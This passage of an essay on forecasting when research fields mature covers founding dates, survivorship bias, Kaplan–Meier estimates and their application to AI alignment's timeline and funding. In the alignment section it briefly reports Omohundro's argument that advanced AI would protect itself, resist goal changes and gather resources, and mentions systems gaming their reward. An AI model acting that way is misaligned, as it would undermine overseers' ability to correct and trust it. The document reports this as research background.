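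For mRNA, one safety problem took up much of the time before 2005, and a pandemic shortened the time after it. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written while the vaccines were still in development, cite reports that a vaccine takes more than ten years on average and that about 90 percent of candidates fail. They describe how, to speed up development, funders provided far more money, teams ran stages in parallel, companies took financial risks they would normally avoid, and regulators prepared to move quickly. If the first mRNA vaccine had taken ten years from January 2020, it would have arrived in 2030, and every interval to a first working product in the mRNA rows would be about ten years longer, even though the research before 2020 would have been the same.

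In quantum computing, researchers could do valuable theory before anyone had a machine to run it on. Shor's algorithm attracted enough money to make the field self-sustaining because a future quantum computer might use it to break encryption. Building that computer is a separate task that has taken up the 30 years since 1996.

Researchers underestimated how hard laser fusion would be. At an event for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, who directs the laboratory that houses the National Ignition Facility, recalled the first estimate, made some sixty years earlier. John Nuckolls, a physicist there, predicted that fusion would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. The successful shot needed about two million, or 2,000 times as much.

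### Getting a short answer or a long one

Someone who wants the interval to be short can count from the decisive result until the field became self-sustaining. Flight took 6 years, mRNA 0 and quantum computing 2. Fusion gives a negative number, which could seem a good enough reason to leave it out. The median of the other three is 2 years.

Someone who wants a long answer can count from the idea to reliable practical output. Flight took 137 years and mRNA took 33, while quantum computing has taken at least 46 and fusion at least 106. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is at least 76 years. The dates for both answers come from the same table.

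Redefining the field can change the measured time even more. A Chinese team published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine against it less than 11 months later. Development took under a year if the field is defined as "vaccines against this virus", but 59 years if the count starts with the discovery of messenger RNA in 1961. Hanney and colleagues, discussing another COVID-19 vaccine, note that the start of the relevant research is always hard to identify and that in this case it was well before 2020.

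The 2022 fusion shot can also be timed from different starting dates. It came 13 years after engineers completed the National Ignition Facility, about 60 years after work on laser fusion began, 84 years after the Langley experiment and 102 years after Eddington's suggestion. All four figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the time it took to achieve ignition.

Timing all four fields the same way, from the first deliberate work until the field became self-sustaining, gives a less striking result of 105, 16, 16 and 17 years. Moving the start of flight to 1899 cuts its time from 105 years to 10. The median barely changes, from 16.5 years to 16, but the mean falls from 38.5 years to under 15. The median is therefore the safer summary when one founding date is in dispute.

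The 16.5-year figure adds little support to the 18-year median that Snodin and Kinniment found, because three of the four fields, and the years in which those three became self-sustaining, come from their study. It is also a poor guide to when a field becomes useful. The time from the first deliberate work to reliable practical output is 132 years for flight, 32 for mRNA, at least 46 for quantum computing and at least 88 for fusion. The median of these times is at least 67 years, four times as long, for the same fields and founding dates.

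## Including the fields that failed or are unfinished

Powered flight, mRNA vaccines, quantum computing and fusion power all lasted long enough to attract historians. Many fields don't, and a forecaster who looks for past cases will find the survivors first. Counting only the fields that succeeded or lasted creates survivorship bias, which usually makes maturation times look shorter than they are. Dating the surviving fields more carefully doesn't correct this bias.

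### Four faults in a sample

| Fault | Which way it pushes the estimate |
|---|---|
| Leaving out fields that died | Too short, and maturity looks too certain |
| Leaving out fields that are unfinished | Too short |
| Including young fields only if they have already matured | Too short, especially for recent fields |
| Choosing famous, ambitious fields | Either way |

Suppose six of ten fields matured after 20 years and the other four died. The average for the successful fields is 20 years. But nobody can tell in advance which group a new field belongs to, so a forecast of 20 years leaves out a 40 percent chance that the field will never mature.

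Slow fields are more likely than quick ones to be unfinished when a study ends, so a forecaster who drops the unfinished fields drops mostly slow ones. Counting unfinished fields as mature on the day the study ends is also wrong, because their real maturation times must be longer.

The third fault, collecting only mature fields, limits how long a recent field can appear to take. Suppose that in every decade a third of new fields take 10 years to mature, a third take 30 and a third take 50. A forecaster collects the mature fields in 2020. Those founded in 1960 have all matured, and their average is 30 years. Of those founded in 1980, only the ones that took 10 or 30 years are in the sample, so the average is 20. Of those founded in 2000, only the 10-year fields are included. Maturation times seem to have fallen from 30 years to 10, although they haven't changed. This fault is harder to repair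 than the second, where the forecaster can restore the unfinished fields that were dropped, because here the unfinished fields were never listed.

This cap may partly explain why genetic circuits was the quickest field in Snodin and Kinniment's study. Work on genetic circuits began in 1995 and the study dates from about 2021, so the field could be counted as a success only if it took 26 years or less, whereas clean meat had about 70 years to qualify.

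Choosing ambitious fields and choosing famous ones bias a forecast in opposite directions. Ambitious goals probably take longer to reach, while a list of famous fields leaves out failures because people mostly remember the projects that worked. A forecaster studying an ambitious field may want to compare it with other ambitious fields, in which case only the bias from fame is a problem.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

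A censored case is a field that had not matured by the time of the study, so researchers know only a minimum for its maturation time. Snodin and Kinniment's study includes two, atomically precise manufacturing and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence. One had gone 31 years without becoming self-sustaining, and the other had gone 40.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is a standard way to estimate the share of cases still waiting for an event at each age, using censored cases too. Medical researchers use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive. The calculation moves through the ages at which at least one field matured. At each of them, n is the number of fields that had been followed to that age without maturing, and d is the number that matured then. The share still waiting, S, is multiplied each time by the fraction that did not mature:

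new S = old S × (1 − d/n)

Applied to the ten fields, it gives the following figures.

| Age in years | Still waiting just before (n) | Matured (d) | Share still waiting (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two unfinished fields count towards n up to ages 31 and 40, then drop out of n without lowering S. By age 63 only clean meat remains, and when it matures S falls from 0.3 straight to 0.

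The mean maturation time is the area under this curve, which is the sum of each stretch of years multiplied by the share still waiting during it:

(5 × 1) + (11 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.6) + (7 × 0.5) + (37 × 0.3) = 31.4 years

The eight successes alone have a mean of 23.5 years, so leaving out the two unfinished fields lowers the estimated mean by nearly eight years. Treating those two as having matured at 31 and 40 years gives a mean of 25.9, which is still much too low. The median changes less. It is 18 years for the successes alone, while the Kaplan–Meier curve reaches one half at 19 years and stays there until 26.

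The mean of 31.4 years in effect depends on a guess that both unfinished fields will take 63 years, because clean meat is the only field in the data that anyone followed beyond 40 years. Setting both to 63 years and averaging all ten times gives exactly the same mean. The estimate would not change if both fields were still unfinished in 2026, at 36 and 45 years. Snodin also warns against taking the curve at face value, since it leaves no chance that a field needs more than 63 years.

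The method also relies on the unfinished fields having the same prospects as any other field of their age, which is doubtful here. According to Snodin and Kinniment, both faced opposition from mainstream scientists and had no early prototypes, while none of the other eight had either problem when they became self-sustaining. If the two have worse prospects than clean meat had at 40, the true mean is higher than 31 years.

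Ten fields is also a very small sample. Three of them had still not matured after 26 years, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If 30 of 100 fields had not matured, the interval would be about 21 to 40 percent.

### Clean meat counted from 2005

The figure of 63 years for clean meat depends on a disputed start date in the 1950s. Counting from the influential 2005 paper gives 8 years instead. Changing the rule for only one field would be a poor way to make an estimate, but it shows how much depends on a single date.

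The events now come at 5, 8, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 years, and the share still waiting falls to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The curve then stays at 0.2 until age 40, where the data end. The median is still about 18 years, but the data no longer determine the mean, because the area under the curve beyond 40 years is unknown. If the two unfinished fields both mature at 50, the mean is 23.3 years. If they both mature at 100, it is 33.3 years, and if they never mature, there is no mean.

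The original curve's estimates for waits of more than 40 years therefore depended entirely on the decision to give a single field, clean meat, a founding date in the 1950s.

A forecaster can still report a restricted mean, which is the average time spent waiting within a fixed window. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) reports a restricted mean lifespan of 6.44 years for scientific software projects, over a 15-year window. For Snodin and Kinniment's fields, the restricted mean over 40 years is 24.5 years with the original date for clean meat and 21.3 years with the later one. The two figures differ by only about three years because neither counts waiting time after year 40.

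### Never, or only late

Some fields will never mature, perhaps because their goal is impossible. A simple model adds them to the curve:

S(t) = p + (1 − p)S0(t)

Here p is the share of fields that never mature, and S0(t) is the share of the others that have not yet matured by age t. As t grows, S0(t) falls towards zero and the curve for all fields levels off at p. If p is above zero, the mean time to maturity across all fields is infinite. If p is above one half, there is no finite median either, because most fields never mature.

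The recalculated curve levels off at 0.2, which could mean either that a fifth of such fields never mature or that the remaining fields mature slowly. The two are hard to distinguish, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, half of all fields never mature and the other half take an average of 20 years, with exponentially distributed times. In the second, every field matures, but the average time is 52 years. The table shows the share of fields that have not yet matured in each case.

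| Age in years | Half never mature | All mature slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 83% |
| 20 | 68% | 68% |
| 60 | 52% | 32% |
| 100 | 50% | 15% |

For the first 20 years the curves differ by less than three percentage points, so a study would need many hundreds of fields to tell them apart. Yet a field that is still immature at 20 has a 27 percent chance of ever maturing under the first curve, and is certain to mature under the second. Only a record much longer than 20 years can separate them, and few fields have one. Clean meat shows the risk of giving up on a field too early. By Snodin and Kinniment's dates, it was about 40 years old in 1990 and took another 23 years to mature.

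Known deaths help to estimate p, provided the forecaster records them correctly. Suppose five of ten fields die at age 10 and the other five mature at 20. If the forecaster enters the dead fields as censored at 10, only five fields remain in the count at 20. All five mature, so the curve falls to zero as if every field had succeeded. The dead fields have to stay in the count of those still waiting. The curve then stops at 0.5, the fraction of fields that never matured.

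The death of a field is hard to date. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes research communities that keep their societies, meetings and journals long after outsiders have lost interest even in contradicting them. He thinks such topics more often fossilise than are refuted in print. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) reports a similar pattern in physics, where new topics spread within a few years but take decades to fade. Using the last paper to date a field's death therefore gives a date that is far too late, while using the peak of activity treats some fields as dead that later revive.

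### How often promising research reaches patients

Medicine has the best evidence on failure, because trials and approvals leave public records. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues selected 101 articles, published in six leading basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. Ioannidis, a member of the team, summarises what had become of those promises about twenty years later.

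| Stage reached | Technologies out of 101 |
|---|---|
| A published randomised trial, by 2003 | 27 |
| At least one such trial with a positive result | 19 |
| Licensed use | 5 |
| Wide use | 1 |

About a quarter of the promising findings in the sample had led to a trial after 20 years. The sample is valuable because the promise was recorded before anyone knew the result. The failure rate depends heavily on the maturity point. If a trial counts as maturity, 73 percent had not matured, and if wide use does, 99 percent had not, though some of the 99 percent may only be late.

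Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, puts this finding in the same sentence as another, that successful discoveries take a median of 24 years to reach a highly cited human study. The two figures come from opposite kinds of sample. According to Morris and colleagues, the researchers who calculated the 24-year median started with papers cited more than 1,000 times and worked backwards to the first description of each discovery. That sample excluded discoveries that led nowhere, so the median describes only successes and can't serve as a forecast for a new discovery.

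*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) shows the same contrast within one set of data. It followed 367 treatments for 54 diseases from the first animal study. Fewer than half had reached any study in people, so a Kaplan–Meier calculation could not give an overall median. Among only the treatments that reached each stage, the medians were 5 years to a first human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. The 10-year figure covers only the 14 treatments that were approved. Of all the treatments followed for at least ten years, 95 percent had not been approved.

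The longest waits in the study were 44 years to a human study, 58 to a randomised trial and 34 to approval, so a treatment that has made no progress for 30 years may still advance. Approval rates also depend on the reference class. Among treatments with ten years of follow-up, 20 percent of those for cancer had been approved, compared with 1 percent of those for circulatory diseases, including stroke. The cancer figure is based on only 15 treatments.

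Even reaching clinical trials is weak evidence that a line of research will succeed. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed treatments for acute injuries that researchers had tested in small rodents. The treatments that moved most often from animals into clinical trials, including the antibiotic minocycline and cooling the body, all later failed or gave inconclusive results in the trials meant to settle whether they worked.

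### How many new topics die

Studies of publications cover far more cases than medical histories do, but their results vary enormously depending on the definitions of a topic and of its death.

Lu, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics*, used the subject headings that librarians assign to index medical papers. They took 1,279 headings for new concepts, added between 2001 and 2010, and followed them to the end of 2019. They counted a topic as "emerged" if at least 25 papers in a single year carried its heading.

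| Outcome by 2019 | Share of topics |
|---|---|
| Not yet emerged | 62% |
| Emerged and lasted | 25% |
| Emerged and faded | 8% |
| Emerged, faded and returned | 5% |

This is close to the right way to draw a sample, because the librarians made their lists without knowing which topics would grow. "Not yet" is also the right wording, since the newest headings had only nine years to grow. But Lu and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 papers, which was higher than the yearly average for three-quarters of the topics, so a large share was bound to miss it. They also excluded headings that the library had since deleted, which may have removed some of the failures.

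The average combines kinds of topic with very different results. Of 13 new headings in technology, industry and agriculture, 11 emerged and lasted, while 262 of the 299 new headings for organisms had not emerged. A forecaster could therefore put the chance of not emerging at 15, 62 or 88 percent, depending on which headings seemed most similar to the case being forecast.

Individual words fall out of use much faster. In *Measuring scientific buzz*, Vasan and West (2018) plotted Kaplan–Meier survival curves for keywords that first appeared in AI papers between 2003 and 2014. Nearly 80 percent did not last beyond their first year, and fewer than 9 percent appeared in more than four papers. The analysis was preliminary, and many of these keywords were probably one author's phrase for something others called by another name.

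The method of grouping papers can change the measured death rate from very high to almost nothing, even when the scientists' work is the same. One method groups papers that later authors cite together, forms new groups every year and links them to the previous year's groups. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, report that about 44 percent of these groups do not continue into the next period. If that happened every year, only about 6 percent would last five years. When they instead grouped papers that cite one another, over at least ten years, the topics were very stable.

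A milder measure is whether a topic shrinks. Of all the topics tracked in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, 9.4 percent lost at least 30 percent of their yearly papers within about three years, while 1.4 percent tripled and reached 100 papers a year. The share with such losses rose from 3.6 percent for the 2017 group to 15.8 percent for the 2022 group, so even a rate based on many thousands of topics can be out of date within a few years.

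These studies track topics and keywords, so they don't give a death rate for fields. A field contains many topics and uses many more keywords, and it can thrive while most of them disappear. The studies do show that most topics don't grow, so a forecaster who remembers only the ones that did has a very unusual sample.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Histories of whole fields that failed to grow are scarce. Snodin and Kinniment looked for fields that had made some progress without becoming self-sustaining, but found them hard to identify and to get data on. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes two fields whose growth he calls especially slow and anemic.

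Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can't save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. The practice began in the 1960s, and by the time Muehlhauser wrote, companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is much the same field as the atomically precise manufacturing in Snodin and Kinniment's list. It has had a small number of advocates since the mid-1980s. When the US government set up a large nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s, it largely left out Eric Drexler, the field's founder, and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

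Muehlhauser allows that both fields may have stalled because their central claims are doubtful. But he also found that their advocates appealed to the public before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of neighbouring sciences, and that cryobiologists and chemists responded by shutting them out. He is very uncertain whether any of this slowed the fields. If it did, part of the delay came from the conflict, so these fields are poor evidence about how hard their technical problems were.

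He chose his cases partly because they resemble early research on the risks of advanced AI and partly because he could find good sources. Two such cases can't show how often fields stall, but they show how sensitive the earlier calculation is to fields that nobody included. Philanthropists have largely kept cryonics going, so it would not count as self-sustaining, and in 2021 it was between 51 and 61 years old. Adding it to the ten fields as an eleventh, unfinished case raises the Kaplan–Meier mean from 31.4 years to 34.3. Adding five unfinished fields of that age instead of one would leave more than half of the sample unfinished after 26 years and raise the median from about 20 years to 63.

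Nobody knows whether Snodin and Kinniment missed five such fields, but it seems quite likely. They found their two unfinished fields through communities they already belonged to, so they would have missed a stalled field that none of their friends followed.

### Companies that were first and failed

Business researchers met the same problem when they asked whether the first company to sell a new kind of product keeps its lead. The databases they used contained only surviving companies and showed pioneers holding about 30 percent of their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used old magazines and books to find out who had really been first. Of the pioneers in 36 product categories, 17 (47 percent) had failed, meaning that the original brand was no longer on sale.

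The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent with the failures counted as zero, and 19 percent for the survivors alone. So leaving out the failures accounts for 9 of the 20 points between Golder and Tellis's figure and the older one. They attribute the other 11 points to differences such as how each study defined and identified a pioneer.

One of those differences matters for dating fields, because people forget pioneers that fail and give the title to a later company. In one of the databases, 52 percent of businesses described themselves as pioneers. 3M was selling a copying machine nine years before Xerox, which many people think of as the first maker. When Xerox entered the market in 1959, a business magazine counted about 30 manufacturers. Golder and Tellis suspected that early market leaders were often recorded as pioneers in surveys, and such leaders entered an average of 13 years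 after the real pioneer. If historians of science make the same mistake, they date a field from when the first successful group began work, and leave out both the earlier failures and the years those failures took.

Golder and Tellis also measured the effect of fame. One of their three samples consisted of categories with a widely acknowledged pioneer, such as Polaroid or Xerox. Only 2 of the 7 pioneers in that sample had failed, or 29 percent, compared with 53 and 50 percent in the other two. Seven cases are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but its direction is what one would expect.

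The 47 percent can't be used to estimate how many fields die, because companies differ from fields and a brand can disappear when a rival makes a better version of a product that works well. The method is much more applicable to fields than the number is.

### Listing the fields first

Golder and Tellis relied on what people had written while each market was forming. They give the example of Howard Johnson's, which a financial magazine described in 1967 as a "Pioneer in restaurant franchising". The chain has since vanished, and a modern reader given that description thinks of McDonald's. A list copied from 1967 would include Howard Johnson's, which someone drawing up a list today would probably leave out.

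*Sealed bets*, whose author's company makes software for spotting new topics, adds that people who test forecasts should fix the date, the full set of candidates, the rule for judging success and the comparison with chance before they can know any results. The set of candidates matters because it changes how often a random pick succeeds. A random pick met the paper's standard for success 1.5 percent of the time among all the topics tracked, but 22 percent of the time among candidates the software had already selected.

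Put together, these ideas give a procedure for sampling fields:

1. Choose a source from a past year that lists new fields, such as a funding agency's report or an index of new subject headings.
2. Write down what counts as a field, and take every entry that qualifies or a random selection of them.
3. Fix the founding rule, the maturity test, the rule for declaring a field dead and the closing year before looking up what happened to any of them.
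4. Follow every field to the closing year, and record whether it matured, died or is unfinished, and at what age.
5. Report the Kaplan–Meier curve and the median if there is one, with a restricted mean in place of a full mean if the curve doesn't reach zero.

A forecaster should count a field only from the age it had reached when the source listed it. A field that began in 1950 and appears on a list from 1980 had already survived 30 years, while fields that began in 1950 and died in 1960 are missing from the list. Counting the surviving field from its founding, rather than from age 30, would make young fields look safer than they were.

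*Time* magazine named clean meat among its fifty breakthrough ideas of 2009, and following all fifty would be fairer than following only the one that people remember. But magazine editors prefer exciting ideas, and by 2026 the list is only 17 years old, too recent to reveal a maturation time of 18 years. A list from 1980 allows 46 years of follow-up, but its fields had no internet and far fewer researchers. Snodin and Kinniment spent 10 to 20 hours on most of their fields. At that rate, a sample of a hundred would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, roughly six months to a year of one person's work.

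## When alignment began, and how much time that leaves

Alignment has no agreed founding date. The rule of thumb about scientific generations uses an age of 10 to 15 years for the field, while the count of person-years in the essay starts in 2001. Other possible dates range from 1960 to 2017 and mark different types of event.

### Five candidate dates

The oldest candidate is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the journal *Science*. He considered a machine that plans for war by playing it as a game. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine could win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until he nearly drowns. A later post on the forum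 LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, remarks on how closely these passages match recent worries about AI. But organised research on the idea came decades after Wiener's paper.

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in 2000 with the aim of building advanced AI. Although founding a research institute would normally count as deliberate work, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field compiled from 323 documented events, therefore dates MIRI from 2005, when it turned to the risks of AI. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) fits the rule better than either year. In it, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design an AI whose goals would be benevolent and stay that way.

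Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is a candidate for the first result in alignment. Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, resist changes to its goals and gather resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. He had no such system to test his argument on.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, served some of the purposes of a founding meeting by giving machine-learning researchers five problems they could start on, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an actual meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter and brought in the field's first big donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy.

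Funding points to the same period. Open Philanthropy gave $1.19 million to technical safety research in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Snodin and Kinniment set the threshold for steady funding at $1 million in 1990 prices, which was about $1.8 million by then, so Open Philanthropy's grants alone exceeded it in 2016. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, also found that researchers began publishing in earnest around 2015.

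The last candidate is the first experimental result to have a large practical effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. The system learned what to aim for from their choices. AI companies later used descendants of this method to train their chatbots. Like any date based on a first result, 2017 leaves out the earlier work.

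### The wait that each date implies

Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields can turn each date into a forecast. The Kaplan–Meier curve for those fields gives S, the share still waiting at each age. Let a be alignment's age at the end of 2026. The median wait lasts until the first age t at which the share still waiting is no more than half what it was at age a:

S(t) ≤ S(a) / 2

median wait = t − a

If alignment began in 2016, it is 10 years old and S(10) is 0.9. The curve first falls below half of that, 0.45, at age 26, so the median wait is 26 − 10 = 16 years.

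| Founding date | Type of event | Age at the end of 2026 | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, Wiener's warning | Idea stated | 66 | beyond the data |
| 2000, Singularity Institute | Organisation founded | 26 | 37 years |
| 2008, Omohundro's paper | First theoretical result | 18 | 8 years |
| 2016, *Concrete Problems* | Shared list of problems | 10 | 16 years |
| 2017, human preferences | First experimental result | 9 | 17 years |

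A median also hides a wide range. For the 2016 start, the middle half of the distribution runs from 7 more years to 53.

The founding rule recommended earlier dates a field from the first documented work whose stated aim was the field's goal. For alignment, that work is *Creating Friendly AI*, and its 2001 date gives a wait of 38 years. The recommended second date is when about five researchers were first in regular contact. This had happened by 2013, when MIRI turned to research in formal mathematics, and a 2013 start gives a wait of 13 years. The two waits differ by 25 years, even though the forecaster used the same ten fields for both.

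### Why one year can add decades

An older founding date doesn't steadily lengthen or shorten the wait. Moving the date from 2008 to 2007 lengthens the wait from 8 years to 44.

If alignment is 18 years old, it has outlasted four of the ten fields, and half of the remaining six had matured by age 26. If it is 19, it has outlasted five. Only two of the remaining five matured at 26, and the next to mature was clean meat, at 63. One extra year of age therefore moves the halfway point from 26 to 63, because no field in the sample matured in between.

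The estimate of 8 years for a 2008 start also depends on how a tie is broken. Three of the six fields had matured by age 26 and the next did not mature until 63, so any wait from 8 to 45 years would divide the fields equally. The rule used here takes the shortest wait. The usual median for an even number of cases is the midpoint, which would be 26.5 years.

The 37-year median wait for a 2000 start depends entirely on clean meat, the only field known to have matured after age 26. Clean meat matured at 63, and 63 − 26 = 37. If its founding date moves from the 1950s to 2005, no field in the data matures after 26, and a 2000 start has no median. The same change cuts the wait for a 2016 start from 16 years to 9 and leaves the wait for a 2008 start at 8.

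The difference between 8 and 37 years is due more to gaps in the sample of ten fields than to anything about alignment. With a hundred fields, the curve would have smaller jumps.

### Whether alignment is already self-sustaining

A more basic problem is that the durations behind the curve end when a field becomes self-sustaining, and alignment may already have reached that point. Snodin and Kinniment judge this by whether a field has varied funders, many research groups and a clear identity.

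Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grant-making platform Manifund, lists 13 funders that gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals may count some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
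| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Eight others | $67 million | $202 million |

The share from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, fell from 72 percent to 54 percent. The field still depends on it heavily, and the list understates how much. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main backers, also supplies $29 million of the $64 million from another funder on the list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But if Coefficient Giving had stopped funding the field in January, the expected total for 2026 would still be about $850 million, more than all 13 funders gave the year before.

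The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it launched, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* could trace only $18.7 million in AI safety grants made before the FTX exchange collapsed in November 2022. The field's recovery from that collapse is evidence that it no longer depends on any one donor. The same history records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and finds that governments became major funders around 2023. Snodin and Kinniment regard money from several governments as common in self-sustaining fields, though not essential. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, runs the Alignment Project, which it reports has £27 million from governments, companies and charities and has announced its first 60 grants.

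Many groups are seeking funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended grants to 114 organisations. A smaller scheme with $1 million received 581 applications and funded 33. Even a fund for corrigibility, the narrow question of how to build an AI system that lets people correct it, had more than a hundred applicants in its first round. For comparison, Snodin reports that about 30 laboratories were working on clean meat in 2012, a year before he and Kinniment judged it self-sustaining.

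Publications have grown even faster than funding. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted 34 safety papers at ten large conferences on AI and its ethics in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found a similar rise on arXiv, from 351 safety papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. The literature is still growing too fast for a forecaster to rely on an established point from the TIME model.

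Identity is the weakest part of the case, because "AI safety" covers much more than alignment. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted over the six years, 567 (26 percent) were on topics plainly about making systems pursue the intended goals, such as alignment training and supervising systems that are hard for people to check. Adding interpretability, the study of how models work inside, raises the share to 61 percent.

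Broader definitions give far larger numbers. ETO, a group that tracks emerging technology, counts about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It searched hundreds of millions of articles rather than ten conferences, but it also used a deliberately loose definition. On that definition the work is spread widely, with ETO's *AI safety* page counting 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024.

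Researchers also disagree about which problems matter most. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts the field into 18 directions. The oldest technical one, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, has mostly faded, while training on human preferences has become so ordinary that many people who use it don't think of it as safety research. Still, quantum computing passed Snodin and Kinniment's test in 1996 with little more than Shor's algorithm and a government seeking proposals. By that standard, alignment has probably passed too, sometime between 2023 and 2026.

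If alignment passed in 2023, it took 22 years from 2001, 15 from 2008 or 7 from 2016, all within the range of the earlier fields. The waits of 8, 16 and 37 years are then forecasts of something that has already happened. Estimating when alignment methods will be dependable requires a different maturity point and durations measured to that point.

### Tom Davidson's framework

All these forecasts count in calendar years, which treats a year in which five people work on a problem the same as a year in which five thousand do. Davidson (2021), a forecaster at Open Philanthropy, tried several ways of counting in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which estimates when AI will match people at nearly every mental task, a level he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be, and used only how much effort had gone in and the fact that nobody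 had succeeded by the end of 2020.

He treated AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. He counted one trial a year since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, which made 64 failures. The rule then gave a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the 16 years to 2036.

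Davidson rejected that figure because of what the rule assumes at the start. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, people at the Dartmouth workshop would have had to expect a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten. Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a much smaller number, the first-trial probability, which he based on how often ambitious technologies had succeeded in the past. Call it 1/X. In his preferred version, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n), so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

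m / (X + n + m − 1)

With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 16/379, or about 4 percent.

The start date made little difference to this result. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 reduces n from 64 to 20, but raises the answer only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent, because X, at 300, is much larger than either value of n. The start date matters more when X is smaller. With X = 100, the same change raises the answer from 9 to 12 percent.

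The choice of what to count as a trial mattered more. Besides calendar years, Davidson tried counting as a trial each 1 percent rise in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1 percent rise in the computing power used for the largest AI system. He expected both to grow quickly, which would mean many more trials before 2036. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

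| Unit of trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a 2000 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The first-trial probability had the largest effect, and Davidson admitted that choosing it was highly subjective. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

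The organisation that published this estimate has since changed its view considerably. In Coefficient Giving's 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety work writes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, citing mainly rapid progress in AI capabilities and fast-growing revenue at AI companies. Davidson had set aside this kind of evidence. Direct evidence of how much work is left in a field should likewise override a forecast based only on the field's age and the effort put into it.

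Davidson's formula can still show what an unbroken curve would mean for alignment. Setting X to 20 gives a new field a median wait of 19 years, the same as on the ten-field curve. After n years without success, the median further wait is 19 + n years.

| Founding date | Ten-field curve | Davidson's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16 years | 29 years |
| 2008 | 8 years | 37 years |
| 2000 | 37 years | 45 years |
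| 1960 | beyond the data | 85 years |

The estimated wait no longer jumps, and each extra year of the field's age adds exactly one year to it. But this smoothness comes from assuming that every year brings the same unknown chance of success, which is hard to believe of a field whose funding has just tripled.

### Counting effort instead of years

DNA nanotechnology is a good argument for counting effort. For about 20 years the field depended largely on one determined researcher, Ned Seeman, and other groups joined in numbers only when his tools had become good enough. Fusion, by contrast, had several national programmes within a few years. The two fields look similar in calendar time but probably differ by a factor of hundreds in person-years.

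Counting effort also makes a disputed founding date less important, because little effort goes into a field in its early years. Some people might date the search for AGI from ancient times, so Davidson gave early years less weight, in proportion to the world's population or economic growth at the time. A forecaster who counts papers on alignment could start in 1960 or in 2000 and get almost the same total.

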